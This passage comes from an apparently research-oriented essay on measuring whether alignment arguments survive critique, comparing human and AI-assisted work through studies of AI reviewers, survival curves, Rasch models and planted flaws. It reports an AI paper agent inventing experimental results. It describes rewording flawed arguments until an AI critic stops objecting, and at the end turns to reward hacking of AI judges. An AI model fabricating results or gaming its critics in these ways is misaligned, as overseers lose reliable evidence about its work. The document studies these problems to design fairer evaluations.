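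*Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* notes that the direction of this bias can vary, as it does between the two worked cases. The doctors at least knew which patients had angiography, whereas a scorer may know how many critics attacked an argument but not how hard each one tried.

Effort can become unequal for several reasons, and they don't all favor the same group:

| Source of the inequality | Whose survival it raises | Evidence |
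|---|---|---|
| Volume of output | AI-assisted, if the number of critics is fixed | Higher output is measured, thinner critique is plausible |
| Length and difficult prose | Whoever writes the longer or harder text | Plausible |
| Knowing or guessing that AI helped | Human if critics attack harder, AI-assisted if they skim | Lower trust is measured, changes in effort are plausible |
| Unwelcome conclusions | Whichever group agrees with the critics | Measured on political and ethical issues |
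| AI critics and adjudicators | Mostly AI-assisted | Measured, with conflicting results |
| Capacity to reply | AI-assisted | Plausible |
| Private screening | AI-assisted | Plausible, with some evidence from simulated peer review |

None of these measurements used alignment arguments.

### More text for the same critics

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2.1 million preprints and found that scientists who started drafting with language models produced 23.7% to 89.3% more papers, depending on their field and background. An 89.3% increase would turn a group of 20 arguments into 38. If critics still wrote only 60 critiques, the survival rate would rise from 74% to about 83% with no change in the arguments' quality.

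Reviewers are already struggling with the volume of submissions. Gault (2026) reports that submissions to the preprint server arXiv doubled in two years, and that arXiv began limiting them because its moderators couldn't keep up. *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (Turner, 2026) describes a journal that rejected a paper unread because the journal had too few reviewers. A scorer shouldn't count an argument rejected unread as having either survived or failed critique.

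More submissions don't always mean less attention for each one, though. Verma (2026) reports in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that a major AI conference received nearly 29,000 papers for 2026, about twice as many as the year before, but its program committee tripled to 28,000 people. It therefore had more reviewers per paper, although many of the new ones may have been less experienced.

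Critique volume biases the comparison only if it also affects the groups differently. If the 120 critiques in the second worked case had been assigned at random to the 80 arguments, each argument would have received 1.5 on average, whoever wrote it. The scores would have been less informative, but neither group would have had an advantage.

Length can have the same effect as volume. Suppose a critic has time to check only ten pages closely, and a flaw is equally likely to be on any page. A critic who would find the flaw 30% of the time in a ten-page argument would find it only about 10% of the time in a thirty-page one. If 40% of the arguments at each length are flawed and two critics check each argument, about 80% of the short arguments would survive, compared with 92% of the long ones.

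AI-assisted arguments are not always longer than human ones. In a simulation of peer review, Li, Gu and colleagues (*LLM-REVal*, 2025) found that papers written by an AI agent were shorter than the human papers, with shorter sentences and paragraphs. The AI papers also used more varied and more difficult words.

Difficult writing may also lead critics to put their effort in the wrong places. Kusumegi and colleagues found that the use of language models had reversed the relationship between complex writing and quality, so that many manuscripts now have complex language but little substance. A critic who still takes sophisticated prose as a sign of careful thought might check an argument less closely than it deserves. Other critics might attack it harder because it looks important, and no one has measured which happens more often.

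### Knowing or guessing that an AI helped

*Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) reviews several studies that found readers trust an author less once they learn that AI contributed to a text, even if the text is no worse. The loss of trust was smaller among people with a positive attitude toward AI.

The result doesn't hold for every kind of writing. *Know Your Author* (2026) describes an experiment in which people read the same short stories with different labels. Labeling a story as AI-written did not reliably change its ratings. Readers who disliked AI were less willing to recommend stories with that label, while those who liked AI penalized them little or not at all. The study was too small to rule out a slight effect in either direction.

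Readers also thought less time had gone into the stories labeled as AI-written, a finding more relevant to critique rounds. A critic who thinks an author spent five minutes on an argument may not want to spend a day attacking it, so a flawed argument could survive. But a critic who expects AI work to be sloppy might look harder for mistakes. Neither line of research measured how long critics worked or how many flaws they found, so the direction of this bias is a guess.

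Removing the author's name wouldn't stop critics from guessing whether an AI wrote the argument. According to the studies in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, people are increasingly bad at telling AI text from human text, even if they know a lot about language models. Some critics would therefore mistake fluent human authors for AIs, which would reduce the difference in critique effort between the two groups but not eliminate it.

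### Unwelcome conclusions

There is much better evidence that people work harder to refute conclusions they dislike. In 1979, the psychologists Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Each study came with criticisms and replies. Both groups found the study that agreed with them more convincing, so reading the criticisms and replies did not remove the bias.

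In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, Edwards and Smith (1996) tested an explanation for this result. They suspected that people accept a welcome argument more or less as it stands, but search their memory for ways to undermine an unwelcome one. If so, people should spend longer on unwelcome arguments and think of more objections to them.

In Edwards and Smith's first experiment, 54 students read 14 one-premise arguments, one for each side of seven issues. On the death penalty, the argument for abolition was that courts might sentence innocent people to death, and the argument for keeping it was that an executed person can never commit another crime. Edwards and Smith told the students to judge only how well each conclusion followed from its premise, and reminded them that this was different from agreeing with it. A computer recorded how long each student spent reading.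 The students then had three minutes per issue to write down whatever came to mind about one of the two conclusions.

On five of the seven issues, students rated unwelcome arguments about half as strong as welcome ones and spent significantly longer reading them. On these issues, students who disagreed with a conclusion also wrote significantly more objections to it than those who agreed. The other two issues, death sentences for minors and blood alcohol checks, showed no significant difference on any of these measures.

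These arguments took about 12 seconds to read, and a professional critic with a week might be more even-handed, but expertise doesn't seem to make people much less biased. *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* reports that people argued against political arguments they disagreed with and accepted the others uncritically. Reading the arguments made their attitudes more extreme, especially among those who knew the most about politics.

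If disliking a conclusion had the same effect as increasing the number of critics from two to four, survival in the first worked case would fall from 80% to 70%. This would bias a comparison between AI-assisted and human work only if the two groups tended to reach different conclusions, which could easily happen. For example, a company might use AI mainly to write arguments that its own models are safe, while independent researchers write most of the arguments that they aren't. Critics who worry about AI would then attack the company's arguments harder, and critics who work for the company might attack the independent researchers' arguments harder.

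### AI critics and AI text

An AI critic that likes a text too much will probably raise fewer serious objections to it, as if it had put in less effort. Researchers at Charles University in Prague asked models to choose between unlabeled AI-written and human-written texts. According to heise online's *AI systems prefer their own texts*, GPT-4 chose the AI-written product description 89% of the time, compared with 36% for people. The models also preferred AI-written scientific texts and film summaries more often than people did.

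Li and colleagues found a smaller preference in their simulation. They took 100 papers that people had submitted to a machine learning conference and had an AI agent write a matching paper from each one's keywords. Three AI reviewers then scored all the papers on a ten-point scale:

| Reviewer | Human papers | AI papers | Human paper scored higher | AI paper scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | 19% | 47% |
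| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | 19% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | 29% | 43% |

The agent never ran its experiments but predicted their results, and Li and colleagues only made sure that the improvements it reported were no larger than those in the matching human paper. That makes the AI papers' higher scores more worrying, because an invented result is a fatal flaw in an empirical paper.

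Li and colleagues also asked people to compare 15 of the pairs without knowing who wrote which paper. In 30 judgments, people preferred the human paper 17 times and the AI paper 10 times, with three ties. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the difference could be due to chance, and because these were the 15 pairs in which the AI reviewers had favored the AI paper most, so people were especially likely to disagree with the AI reviewers.

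In a separate test, an AI rewrote 40% of the paragraphs in human papers without changing what they reported, and the average score from AI reviewers rose from 5.69 to 5.94. Style alone can therefore improve a score, and human authors can get much of the same advantage by using AI to polish their papers.

#### Is it favoritism or leniency?

Real peer review suggests a different explanation. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analyzed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from machine learning conferences, using word frequencies to estimate which texts were written with AI help. At one conference, AI-assisted reviewers gave higher scores than other reviewers did, by 0.25 points for human papers and 0.63 points for AI-assisted papers. The larger gap for AI-assisted papers looks like favoritism toward AI text.

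The effect disappeared once Sharma and colleagues accounted for paper quality. AI-assisted reviewers were more lenient toward all weak papers, and more of the AI-assisted papers were weak. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) found the same leniency when GPT-5-mini reviewed 1,441 papers. The model inflated its ratings of weak papers but agreed more closely with human reviewers about strong ones.

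Even if AI critics favor neither group, going easy on weak arguments would distort a survival score, because the group with more weak arguments would gain the most. At those conferences, the AI-assisted papers would have benefited, and the score would have understated how much better the human papers were.

Studies of models judging their own work don't agree either. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a comparison of 20 models in which the more capable ones were no less biased toward their own output, and were sometimes more biased. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), the bias followed the identity researchers told a model it had, even when that was false. This suggests that hiding the author's identity could reduce the bias. But Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* reports that two coding agents did not rate code more favorably when it was labeled as coming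 from their own company's model.

Bias is hard to isolate in these studies because an AI's own output may really be better. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* notes that this could explain part of models' preference for their own output, but also that models favor the judgments of other models in the same family. An AI critic from the same family as the AI author is therefore probably a poor choice for a fair comparison.

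AI adjudicators can also distort the comparison, because they judge critiques as well as arguments. A judge that overrates AI-written critiques, as the untrained Qwen model did, would count too many arguments as defeated in both groups. The effect would be larger for the human group if AI critics wrote most of the attacks on it and human critics attacked the AI-assisted work.

#### Papers about risks

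Li and colleagues found another bias that could matter a lot for alignment. They paired papers about the limits and dangers of AI models, such as fairness audits and studies of attacks, with papers that proposed new methods and had the same scores from human reviewers. The AI reviewers scored the first group 0.31 to 0.48 points lower. Revising those papers in response to the AI's own reviews hardly helped, and GPT-5.5's average score for them fell from 5.00 to 4.75 after five revisions.

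Human-written papers scored lower the more negative words their abstracts contained, while AI-written papers scored higher. The AI's abstracts stayed positive in tone however many negative words they contained, and Li and colleagues speculate that alignment training biases the AI reviewers toward a positive tone. A human researcher who bluntly explains why a safety method will fail could therefore get a lower score than an AI that makes the same point in a positive tone.

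### Who has time to reply

An AI author can answer every critique within minutes, while a human author may have time for only the most important ones. In the earlier example of a sound argument facing five mistaken critiques, replying to all five raised the argument's chance of survival from 59% to 77%. An author with time to answer only two would raise it to 66%.

This advantage may be small. Sharma and colleagues cite an estimate that 75–81% of conference reviews don't change after the authors reply. Replies could matter more in a critique round, where a single ruling can defeat an argument. AI authors can also lose the advantage by conceding to critics who are wrong, as the small models did in Abbasloo and Cheng's experiment. No one has compared how well human and AI-assisted authors defend alignment arguments.

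### Arguments that have already met their critics

Critique effort can also become unequal before the public round. An AI-assisted author can run the public critics in private, revise whatever they criticize and submit the result. The comparison then looks fair because the scorer gives both groups the same critics and budget.

Suppose the critic is a single AI model that anyone can use. It can notice 60% of fatal flaws, and running it enough times reveals all of them. It never notices the other 40%. In the public round, it defeats 24 of the 40 flawed human arguments, so 76 of the 100 survive. The AI-assisted author has already found the same 24 flaws in private, and could have repaired them, dropped those arguments or reworded them until the model stopped objecting:

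| | Arguments submitted | Survival | Chance that a survivor is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, no screening | 100 | 76% | 79% |
| AI-assisted, flaws repaired | 100 | 100% | 84% |
| AI-assisted, flawed arguments dropped | 76 | 100% | 79% |
| AI-assisted, flaws hidden by rewording | 100 | 100% | 60% |

The AI-assisted group gets a perfect score in every case. Its surviving arguments are slightly better than the human ones if the author repaired the flaws, exactly as good if the author dropped the flawed arguments, and much worse if the author reworded them. The scores are the same because the public round's detection rate on the submitted AI-assisted arguments is zero, so surviving it doesn't change the odds that any of them is sound.

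Planting flaws in fresh arguments wouldn't reveal the problem. The scorer would correctly find that the model catches 60% of the planted flaws, and might then apply that rate to both groups. But that rate would be accurate only for the human arguments, because the model had not already screened them.

The closest evidence on how often private screening repairs an argument comes from another part of the simulation by Li and colleagues, in which an AI revised low-scoring papers using the AI reviews and the same reviewer models scored them again. Average scores rose for both human and AI papers with all three reviewers. With GPT-5.5, for example, they rose from 4.99 to 5.29 for human papers and from 5.37 to 5.80 for AI papers.

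Li and colleagues then looked at 22 revised papers and listed the objections that the AI reviewers no longer raised. They set aside 56 that would have required new work, such as another experiment. People checked the other 174 and found that the revisions had addressed only 81. The other 93 problems were still in the papers.

Rewording may have hidden some of these problems. Others may have gone unmentioned by chance, because a model often raises different objections each time it reads a paper. An author who keeps revising until a critic finds nothing will benefit from both effects, and will probably end up with some arguments that survive despite their flaws.

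Private screening can be honest. Careful researchers have always shown drafts to colleagues, and human authors can run an AI critic too. But colleagues usually aren't the people who will attack the argument in public, and they lose patience after a few drafts. An AI-assisted author can run the public critic a thousand times overnight, and the submitted text won't show it.

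## Correcting scores for unequal critics and effort

Preventing an unfair comparison is easier than correcting one. Before the critique starts, a scorer can assign critics at random, hide who wrote each argument and fix how much effort critics spend on each one. If the effort is still unequal, or if flaws in one group of arguments are harder to find, the scorer can adjust the results afterwards, but each adjustment depends on assumptions that may be false.

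### Random assignment and fixed budgets

A scorer might have 100 human arguments, 100 AI-assisted ones and a pool of 40 critics. The scorer removes the authors' names, sorts the arguments by subject and randomly assigns each one three critics who know the subject. Each critic attacks about 15 arguments and spends six hours on each. Some critics will be better or harsher than others, but each is as likely to get a human argument as an AI-assisted one, so with enough arguments the differences roughly cancel out.

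Random assignment stops critics from choosing their targets, but they can still work harder on some arguments than on others. Their effort may depend on who they think wrote an argument, so the scorer can ask for their guesses afterwards and check whether the arguments they attributed to AI received more hours or more objections. This check is imperfect, since a critic may guess that an argument came from an AI because it turned out to be bad.

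Critics also shouldn't know which arguments contain planted flaws, or how many. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) tested AI models with such a hint. When GPT-4o was told the true number of errors in a passage, its score for reporting the right number rose from 0.81 to almost 1, but the overlap between the errors it described and the real ones rose only from 0.36 to 0.38. The hint did help one Claude model find more of the real errors, which would also make a measured detection rate misleading.

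The stopping rule also has to be fixed. Suppose both groups have 40 flawed arguments out of 100, and two critics who each find 30% of flaws critique every argument. About 80 arguments survive in each group. If a suspicious scorer then orders a third critique for the AI-assisted survivors only, about 74 survive in that group, creating a six-point gap even though both groups started with the same number of flawed arguments.

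Equal effort is harder to define. Equal hours make sense among human critics, but an hour of a person's time is hardly comparable to an hour of a model's. Equal numbers of critiques don't ensure equal scrutiny either. In *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI peer reviewers, one AI system found 64% of a pooled list of critical flaws, while human reviews found 31%. If that system reviewed one group of arguments and people reviewed the other, the comparison would be badly unequal even if each argument got one review. Equal spending puts people and models on one scale, but the result would change whenever a company cut its prices.

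A fair comparison of human and AI-assisted arguments requires critics to be equally likely to defeat a flawed argument in either group, and equally likely to defeat a sound one. Any real difference in survival then comes from the arguments. Meeting this condition may take quite unequal effort. If one critic finds 70% of the flaws in human work but only 40% of those in AI-assisted work, two critics would find 64% of the AI-assisted flaws and three would find 78%, so the AI-assisted arguments need between two and three times as many critics.

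Equal review effort is still the right choice for predicting how each kind of work would fare under the review a laboratory can provide, but equal detection rates are better for comparing the quality of the work. A scorer can't set the detection rate directly, so the practical approach is to fix the hours or attempts, measure the detection rate and adjust for any difference.

### Curves of survival against effort

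A scorer can also record how much effort it took to defeat each argument. The scorer can then use arguments that received different amounts of critique.

Suppose critics attack ten arguments and defeat two on the first day. The money then runs out for four of the remaining eight, so on the second day the critics attack only the other four, and they defeat one. Seven of the ten were never defeated, so the raw score is 70%. But the critics might also have defeated some of the four arguments they stopped attacking.

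Medical statisticians have the same problem when patients leave a trial before it ends. They call those observations *censored*: the patient survived at least that long, and nobody knows what happened later. The usual solution is the Kaplan–Meier estimate. If $n_i$ arguments are still under attack at stage $i$ and $k_i$ of them fall, the estimated share that survives through stage $t$ is

$$
\hat{S}(t) = \prod_{i \le t} \left(1 - \frac{k_i}{n_i}\right)
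$$

In the example, this is 8/10 × 3/4, or 60%. The record for an undefeated argument always includes how long it survived, for example "survived at least twelve hours".

These curves would have removed the false gap in the last section's first case, where human arguments scored 80% after two critics each and AI-assisted arguments scored 65% after six. The AI-assisted curve is also at 80% after two critics, so the scorer would compare the groups at that point and make no claim about how the human arguments would have done against a third critic.

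The shape of a curve can also reveal differences that one percentage hides. An earlier example compared an AI whose training had fixed its easy flaws with one whose training had only replaced them with hard ones. After a single critic, their arguments survived at almost the same rate. If critics work independently, the rates separate as more of them attack:

| Critics per argument | Human | AI, easy flaws fixed | AI, easy flaws replaced |
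|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 95% | 93% |
| 5 | 66% | 85% | 77% |
| 10 | 59% | 79% | 66% |
| 20 | 53% | 73% | 55% |
| Share that is sound | 50% | 70% | 50% |

If a curve is still falling when the budget runs out, the survivors probably include many flawed arguments. A flat curve is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the remaining arguments are sound or that these critics can't find their flaws.

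The estimate also assumes that critics' decisions to stop attacking an argument did not depend on its quality. If they had dropped the four arguments in the first example because they looked sound, and they were, the right answer would have been 70% and the curve too low. Fixing the budget in advance prevents this.

It is better to measure effort on the horizontal axis by the number of critics, each working a fixed number of hours, than by total hours. One critic working for ten days will run out of ideas, so a curve plotted against total hours may flatten and then drop when a new critic starts.

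### Rating arguments and critics together

Chess ratings adjust for the strength of the opponent, and a scorer might hope to adjust survival in the same way. Marro and colleagues used a version of the Bradley–Terry model, which underlies many such ratings, to rank AI models on mathematics. The probability that model $b$'s answer to the $i$-th question by model $a$ survives is

$$
P(\text{survives}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_b - \alpha_a - \delta_{a,i})}}
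$$

Here $\beta_b$ is the strength of the model that answers, $\alpha_a$ is the strength of the model that asks and attacks, and $\delta_{a,i}$ is how much harder this question is than the asking model's usual ones. The answer has a 50% chance of surviving if the three terms in brackets come to 0, and a 73% chance if they come to 1.

The model predicted outcomes on held-out questions with 92% accuracy, compared with 65% for a prediction based only on the overall rate. But $\alpha_a$ combines the ability to write hard questions with the ability to find errors. Marro and colleagues considered estimating these abilities separately but decided against it because a surviving answer has two possible explanations. Either the question was easy, which should lower the rating for writing questions and raise the answerer's, or the critic missed an error, which should lower the critic's rating. The recorded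 outcome is the same in both cases, so the data can't determine which rating to change.

Alignment arguments don't usually come with a question written by the critic, but an argument may still survive either because it is good or because its critic is weak. Marro and colleagues mention a partial solution, which they left for future work. If GPT-5.2 upholds an objection to an answer that GPT-3.5 accepted, the disagreement is evidence about the two critics that doesn't depend on how hard the question was.

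Many-facet Rasch models, which examiners use to correct for strict and lenient markers, are built on comparisons of this kind. As *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) explains, these models put the people being tested, the test items and the raters on a single scale. With only two outcomes and no separate test items, the model reduces to

$$
\log \frac{P(\text{argument } n \text{ survives critic } j)}{P(\text{critic } j \text{ defeats argument } n)} = \theta_n - \lambda_j
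$$

where $\theta_n$ is the argument's strength and $\lambda_j$ is the critic's severity. Suppose every argument has a strength of 1, a lenient critic has a severity of 0 and a strict one has a severity of 2. An argument survives the lenient critic 73% of the time and the strict one 27% of the time. If the lenient critic sees only human arguments and the strict one only AI-assisted arguments, the model can't separate severe critics from weak arguments. If both critics attack enough of the same arguments, it can estimate the difference in severity and remove it.

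Using several critics per argument therefore solves part of the problem. The model can estimate which critics are more severe than others, but not how severe they are overall, because adding 1 to every argument's strength and every critic's severity leaves its predictions unchanged. So its estimates can be used to rank arguments, but not to determine how many are sound. They also don't distinguish critics who find more real flaws from critics who are better at persuading the adjudicator to accept worthless objections.

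A more serious weakness for this comparison is that the basic model gives each critic a single severity. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that constant severity may be unrealistic when raters are biased toward some of the people they rate. A scorer could give each critic one severity for human arguments and another for AI-assisted ones, which would reveal a critic who is unusually hard on AI-assisted work compared with colleagues. But if every critic misses more of the flaws in AI-assisted work, the scores will look the same as if the AI-assisted arguments were better, and adding critics from the same pool won't show which explanation is right.

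Critics may also become more or less severe during the project, for instance as they get tired or learn from earlier rulings. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends monitoring this. A scorer could do so by giving critics some of the same arguments near the beginning and the end. If the model fits badly, *Rating the Raters* (2026) advises against adjusting it until it fits. In the Rasch tradition, a poor fit is evidence that something is wrong with the raters, the items or the idea of measuring them on one scale.

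Cases with known answers can show how reliable a critic is, which comparisons between critics can't. Stan and Napoletano (2026), in *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, had panels of three language models debate factual claims and estimated each model's reliability from its record on labelled cases. About 25 labels were enough for these estimates. Agreement alone was a poor guide, since unanimous panels were wrong 18% of the time. The researchers also planted panel members that persistently argued for wrong answers. The planted members' estimated reliability was so low, around 20%, that the method counted their support for an answer as evidence against it.

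The method works only if the unreliability shows up in the labelled cases, stays stable afterwards and can be traced to a particular member. A critic who works hard on the labelled arguments and gets lazy later keeps a higher weight than they deserve. Someone would also have to produce labelled cases for alignment arguments, most obviously by planting flaws.

### Estimating unseen flaws from overlap

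Before planting anything, a scorer can apply the overlap formula introduced earlier. If one team finds 12 flaws in an argument, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6, or 20 flaws. Together the teams have found 16 different flaws, so an estimated 4 remain unfound.

For a survival score, counting defeated arguments is more useful. If one team defeats 30 of 100 arguments, another defeats 25, and both defeat the same 15, the estimate is 30 × 25 / 15, or 50 flawed arguments. Together the teams defeat 40 of these, a combined detection rate of 80%. The scorer can calculate this rate separately for human and AI-assisted arguments without an answer key. The method requires both teams to attack every argument, including those the other team has already defeated.

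Software engineers have tried this method since the 1970s. In an early application to formal inspections, the total number of defects was unknown, so the researchers asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) ran a better test in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, using records from experiments at NASA in which software professionals inspected requirements documents containing 15 to 29 known defects. They used these records to form teams of two to six inspectors, estimated the total number of defects from each team's results with six formulas, and compared the estimates with the known totals.

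The estimates were generally too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no formula met the researchers' standard of a typical error below 20% and no wild overestimates. The formula they considered best gave estimates that were typically 27% too low with three inspectors, but it improved with four or more. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found that the method underestimated the remaining faults, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues report in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* that most evaluations recommended the same formula as Briand and colleagues, but that engineers had little experience of using it in practice.

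The estimates come out low because some flaws are easier to find than others. Both teams find the easy ones, so their lists overlap a lot and the estimated number of remaining flaws is too small. The extreme case is a flaw that neither team can see. If the argument in the first example also had 10 of these, the estimate would still be 20.

This makes the method particularly risky for AI critics. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, compared reviews of 82 scientific papers. When they paired criticisms by different reviewers of the same paper, 21% of the pairs from two AI reviewers made the same point, compared with about 3% of the pairs from two human reviewers. The AI reviewers' shorter lists may explain part of the difference, since each could raise at most five criticisms. Still, if two AI critics keep finding the same flaws, a scorer would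 conclude that few are left.

Worthless critiques cause the opposite error. If each team in the first example also persuaded the adjudicator to uphold three bogus flaws, all different, the lists would have 15 and 13 entries with 6 in common, and the estimate would rise from 20 to about 33. Ecologists make the equivalent mistake when they misread a genetic sample and record a "ghost", an animal that doesn't exist and so can't be caught again.

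Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, measured this inflation on the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They used the overlap formula to estimate how often parts of the proof use material from other files, with a complete index as one list and a text search as the other. About 82% of the search's matches were real, and the estimate was 1.22 times the true number, as the algebra predicts (1/0.82).

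Blind spots push the estimate down and bogus flaws push it up, so a plausible total may come from two large errors that offset each other. A scorer could report the overlap estimate as a warning when it indicates that many flaws remain, but a low estimate is much weaker evidence that few remain.

### Correcting with planted flaws

Planting uses the same arithmetic, except that the experimenter's own list of inserted flaws replaces the first team's list. The share of these flaws that the critics find gives a detection rate for each group.

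Suppose critics catch 70% of the fatal flaws planted in human arguments and 40% of those planted in AI-assisted ones. In the original arguments, they find fatal flaws in 28% of the human group and 20% of the AI-assisted group. The AI-assisted work appears better, with 80% survival against 72%. But if 28% is only 70% of the flawed human arguments, 40% of them are flawed. If 20% is only 40% of the flawed AI-assisted arguments, half of them are flawed:

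| | Human | AI-assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 72% | 80% |
| Fatal flaws found | 28% | 20% |
| Planted flaws caught | 70% | 40% |
| Estimated share flawed | 40% | 50% |

The correction reverses the ranking. It treats every defeat as deserved, though, and some won't be. If critics defeat a share $a$ of the arguments, and $d$ and $f$ are the detection and false-alarm rates, the estimated share that is flawed is

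$$
\hat{q} = \frac{a - f}{d - f}
$$

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for AI judges. In the example, if the false-alarm rate is 10% in both groups, the estimates fall to 30% for human arguments and 33% for AI-assisted ones. If it is 15%, they fall to 24% and 20%, and the AI-assisted work is ahead again. The ranking changes at a false-alarm rate of about 13%.

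Measuring $f$ requires arguments known to be sound, and alignment has hardly any. The defeat rates of the original arguments set an upper limit on $f$, since some of those defeats must be deserved. In the example, a shared false-alarm rate could be anything up to 20%, and either ranking is possible within that range. A second panel of adjudicators could narrow the range by rechecking the upheld critiques.

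#### Why each group needs its own rate

Applying one detection rate to both groups takes less work than measuring a rate for each, but it can make the comparison less accurate than leaving the scores uncorrected. In Fiedler (2026), *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, an AI judge graded two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with a shared set of error rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded the true difference.

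The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Using a separate error rate for each model removed the false certainty, but the resulting interval ran from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead. The formula divides by $d - f$, which was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers, so small errors in the measured rates caused very large errors in the corrected score. Another method, which relied more on answers with known grades, at least got the direction of the difference right. That method can't be used here because nobody can supply the true grades of real alignment arguments.

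Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's error rates for each group with confidence intervals, and weakening the conclusion if the judge is poor or the rates differ a lot. If the judge flags nothing, no correction is possible, because the formula can't recover defects from a count of zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of work by AI agents in which the automatic judge flagged nothing, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

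Even with good critics, it takes many planted flaws to measure detection rates precisely. With 50 in each group, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 57% to 83% where the measured rate is 70%, and from 26% to 54% where it is 40%. The estimated share of flawed arguments would then range from 34% to 49% for the human group and from 37% to 77% for the AI-assisted group. Those ranges overlap, so the reversal could be due to chance.

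#### Why planted flaws may be too easy

Software engineers began planting defects in the 1970s. Briand and colleagues report the objection that people found it hard to plant realistic defects, and that the planted ones were much easier to find than natural ones.

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tests AI reviewers by planting errors in papers. A typical planted error changes a speed-up of 2.25 times to 2.5 times in one part of a paper and leaves the correct figure in the results, so a reviewer can catch it by comparing two numbers. An author who makes a real mistake usually builds the rest of the argument around it, so there is no contradiction to notice.

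Planted flaws also tend to be additions or changes, which are easier to catch than omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI models reviewing an answer key caught items that didn't belong six to seven times as often as missing items. A scorer who planted only false statements could therefore greatly overestimate how often critics notice that the builder has forgotten the mixed reporter.

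Detection rates can also vary widely between other kinds of error. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted 177 errors in astrophysics papers. With a simple prompt, GPT-5.5 caught 22% of one type and 80% of another. Rates varied even more between reviewers. Two open-weight systems built for reviewing caught at most 2.3% of the errors, while the best single model caught about 62%. A detection rate therefore applies only to the critic and mix of flaws used to measure it.

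If critics find natural flaws only half as often as planted ones, the estimates in the example rise from 40% and 50% to 80% and 100%. The ranking stays the same, but far less of the work appears sound. If natural flaws are harder to find only in the human arguments, the estimates are 80% and 50%, and the ranking reverses again.

A scorer can reduce this problem by planting mistakes that people and AI systems have really made. In the NASA experiments, the experimenters put back defects that had occurred while people wrote the documents or that engineers had discovered later in development. People who write alignment arguments could similarly supply errors from their own earlier drafts, including considerations they had at first forgotten. Somebody eventually caught these errors, so they may be easier to find than errors nobody has caught. But they would probably give a more realistic detection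 rate than errors invented for a test.

### What a comparison costs

All these methods need more arguments than one might expect. To tell survival rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ apart, the number of arguments needed in each group is approximately

$$
n = \frac{7.85\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}
$$

The constant 7.85 comes from the usual standards in medical trials, which are an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. Distinguishing an 80% survival rate from 65% takes about 135 arguments per group, from 70% about 290, and from 75% about 1,090.

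These figures assume that the arguments are independent. If each author contributes five arguments, and survival is correlated at 0.2 among arguments by the same author, the number of arguments needed per group rises by a factor of 1.8, from 135 to about 243. Arguments that rely on the same theory would have a similar effect. Matching human and AI-assisted arguments on the same question could offset some of this increase, provided that some questions produce weak arguments from everyone.

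Correcting for detection rates takes even more data. In the planted-flaw example, distinguishing a group in which 40% of arguments are flawed from one in which 50% are would take about 1,100 arguments per group, even if the scorer knew both detection rates exactly and critics never defeated a sound argument. With perfect critics, it would take about 385.

Human critics would account for most of the hours. Three critics spending six hours on each of 270 arguments would need about 4,900 hours, or well over two years of full-time work. Adjudication takes less time. The experts recruited by Kim and colleagues spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms, less than ten minutes each, and Marro and colleagues' adjudicators took about half an hour for each mathematical critique. At those speeds, adjudicating 810 critiques would take between 130 and 400 hours.

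AI critics are far cheaper than human critics. Marro and colleagues paid about $3,300 for all the model use in their project, including trial runs. But if the models can't detect one group's flaws, running them more often won't make the comparison fairer. A reasonable compromise would be to have AI critics attack every argument and human critics attack a random sample from each group. This would show whether people find more flaws that the models missed in one group than in the other.

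Finding enough arguments may be harder than paying for the critics. ARC's contest attracted 197 proposals, fewer than the 270 arguments needed to distinguish an 80% survival rate from a 65% one. With only 30 comparable arguments per group, a scorer could reliably detect only a very large gap, such as 80% survival against 47%.

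## How authors can raise survival without improving the argument

All these corrections assume that authors write the same arguments whether or not anyone scores them. That is unrealistic once a survival score determines who gets funding, or which outputs an AI model learns to repeat. An author can then raise the score by improving the argument or just by making it harder to defeat.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an AI judge's score $J$ as a sum of three terms:

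$$
J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon
$$

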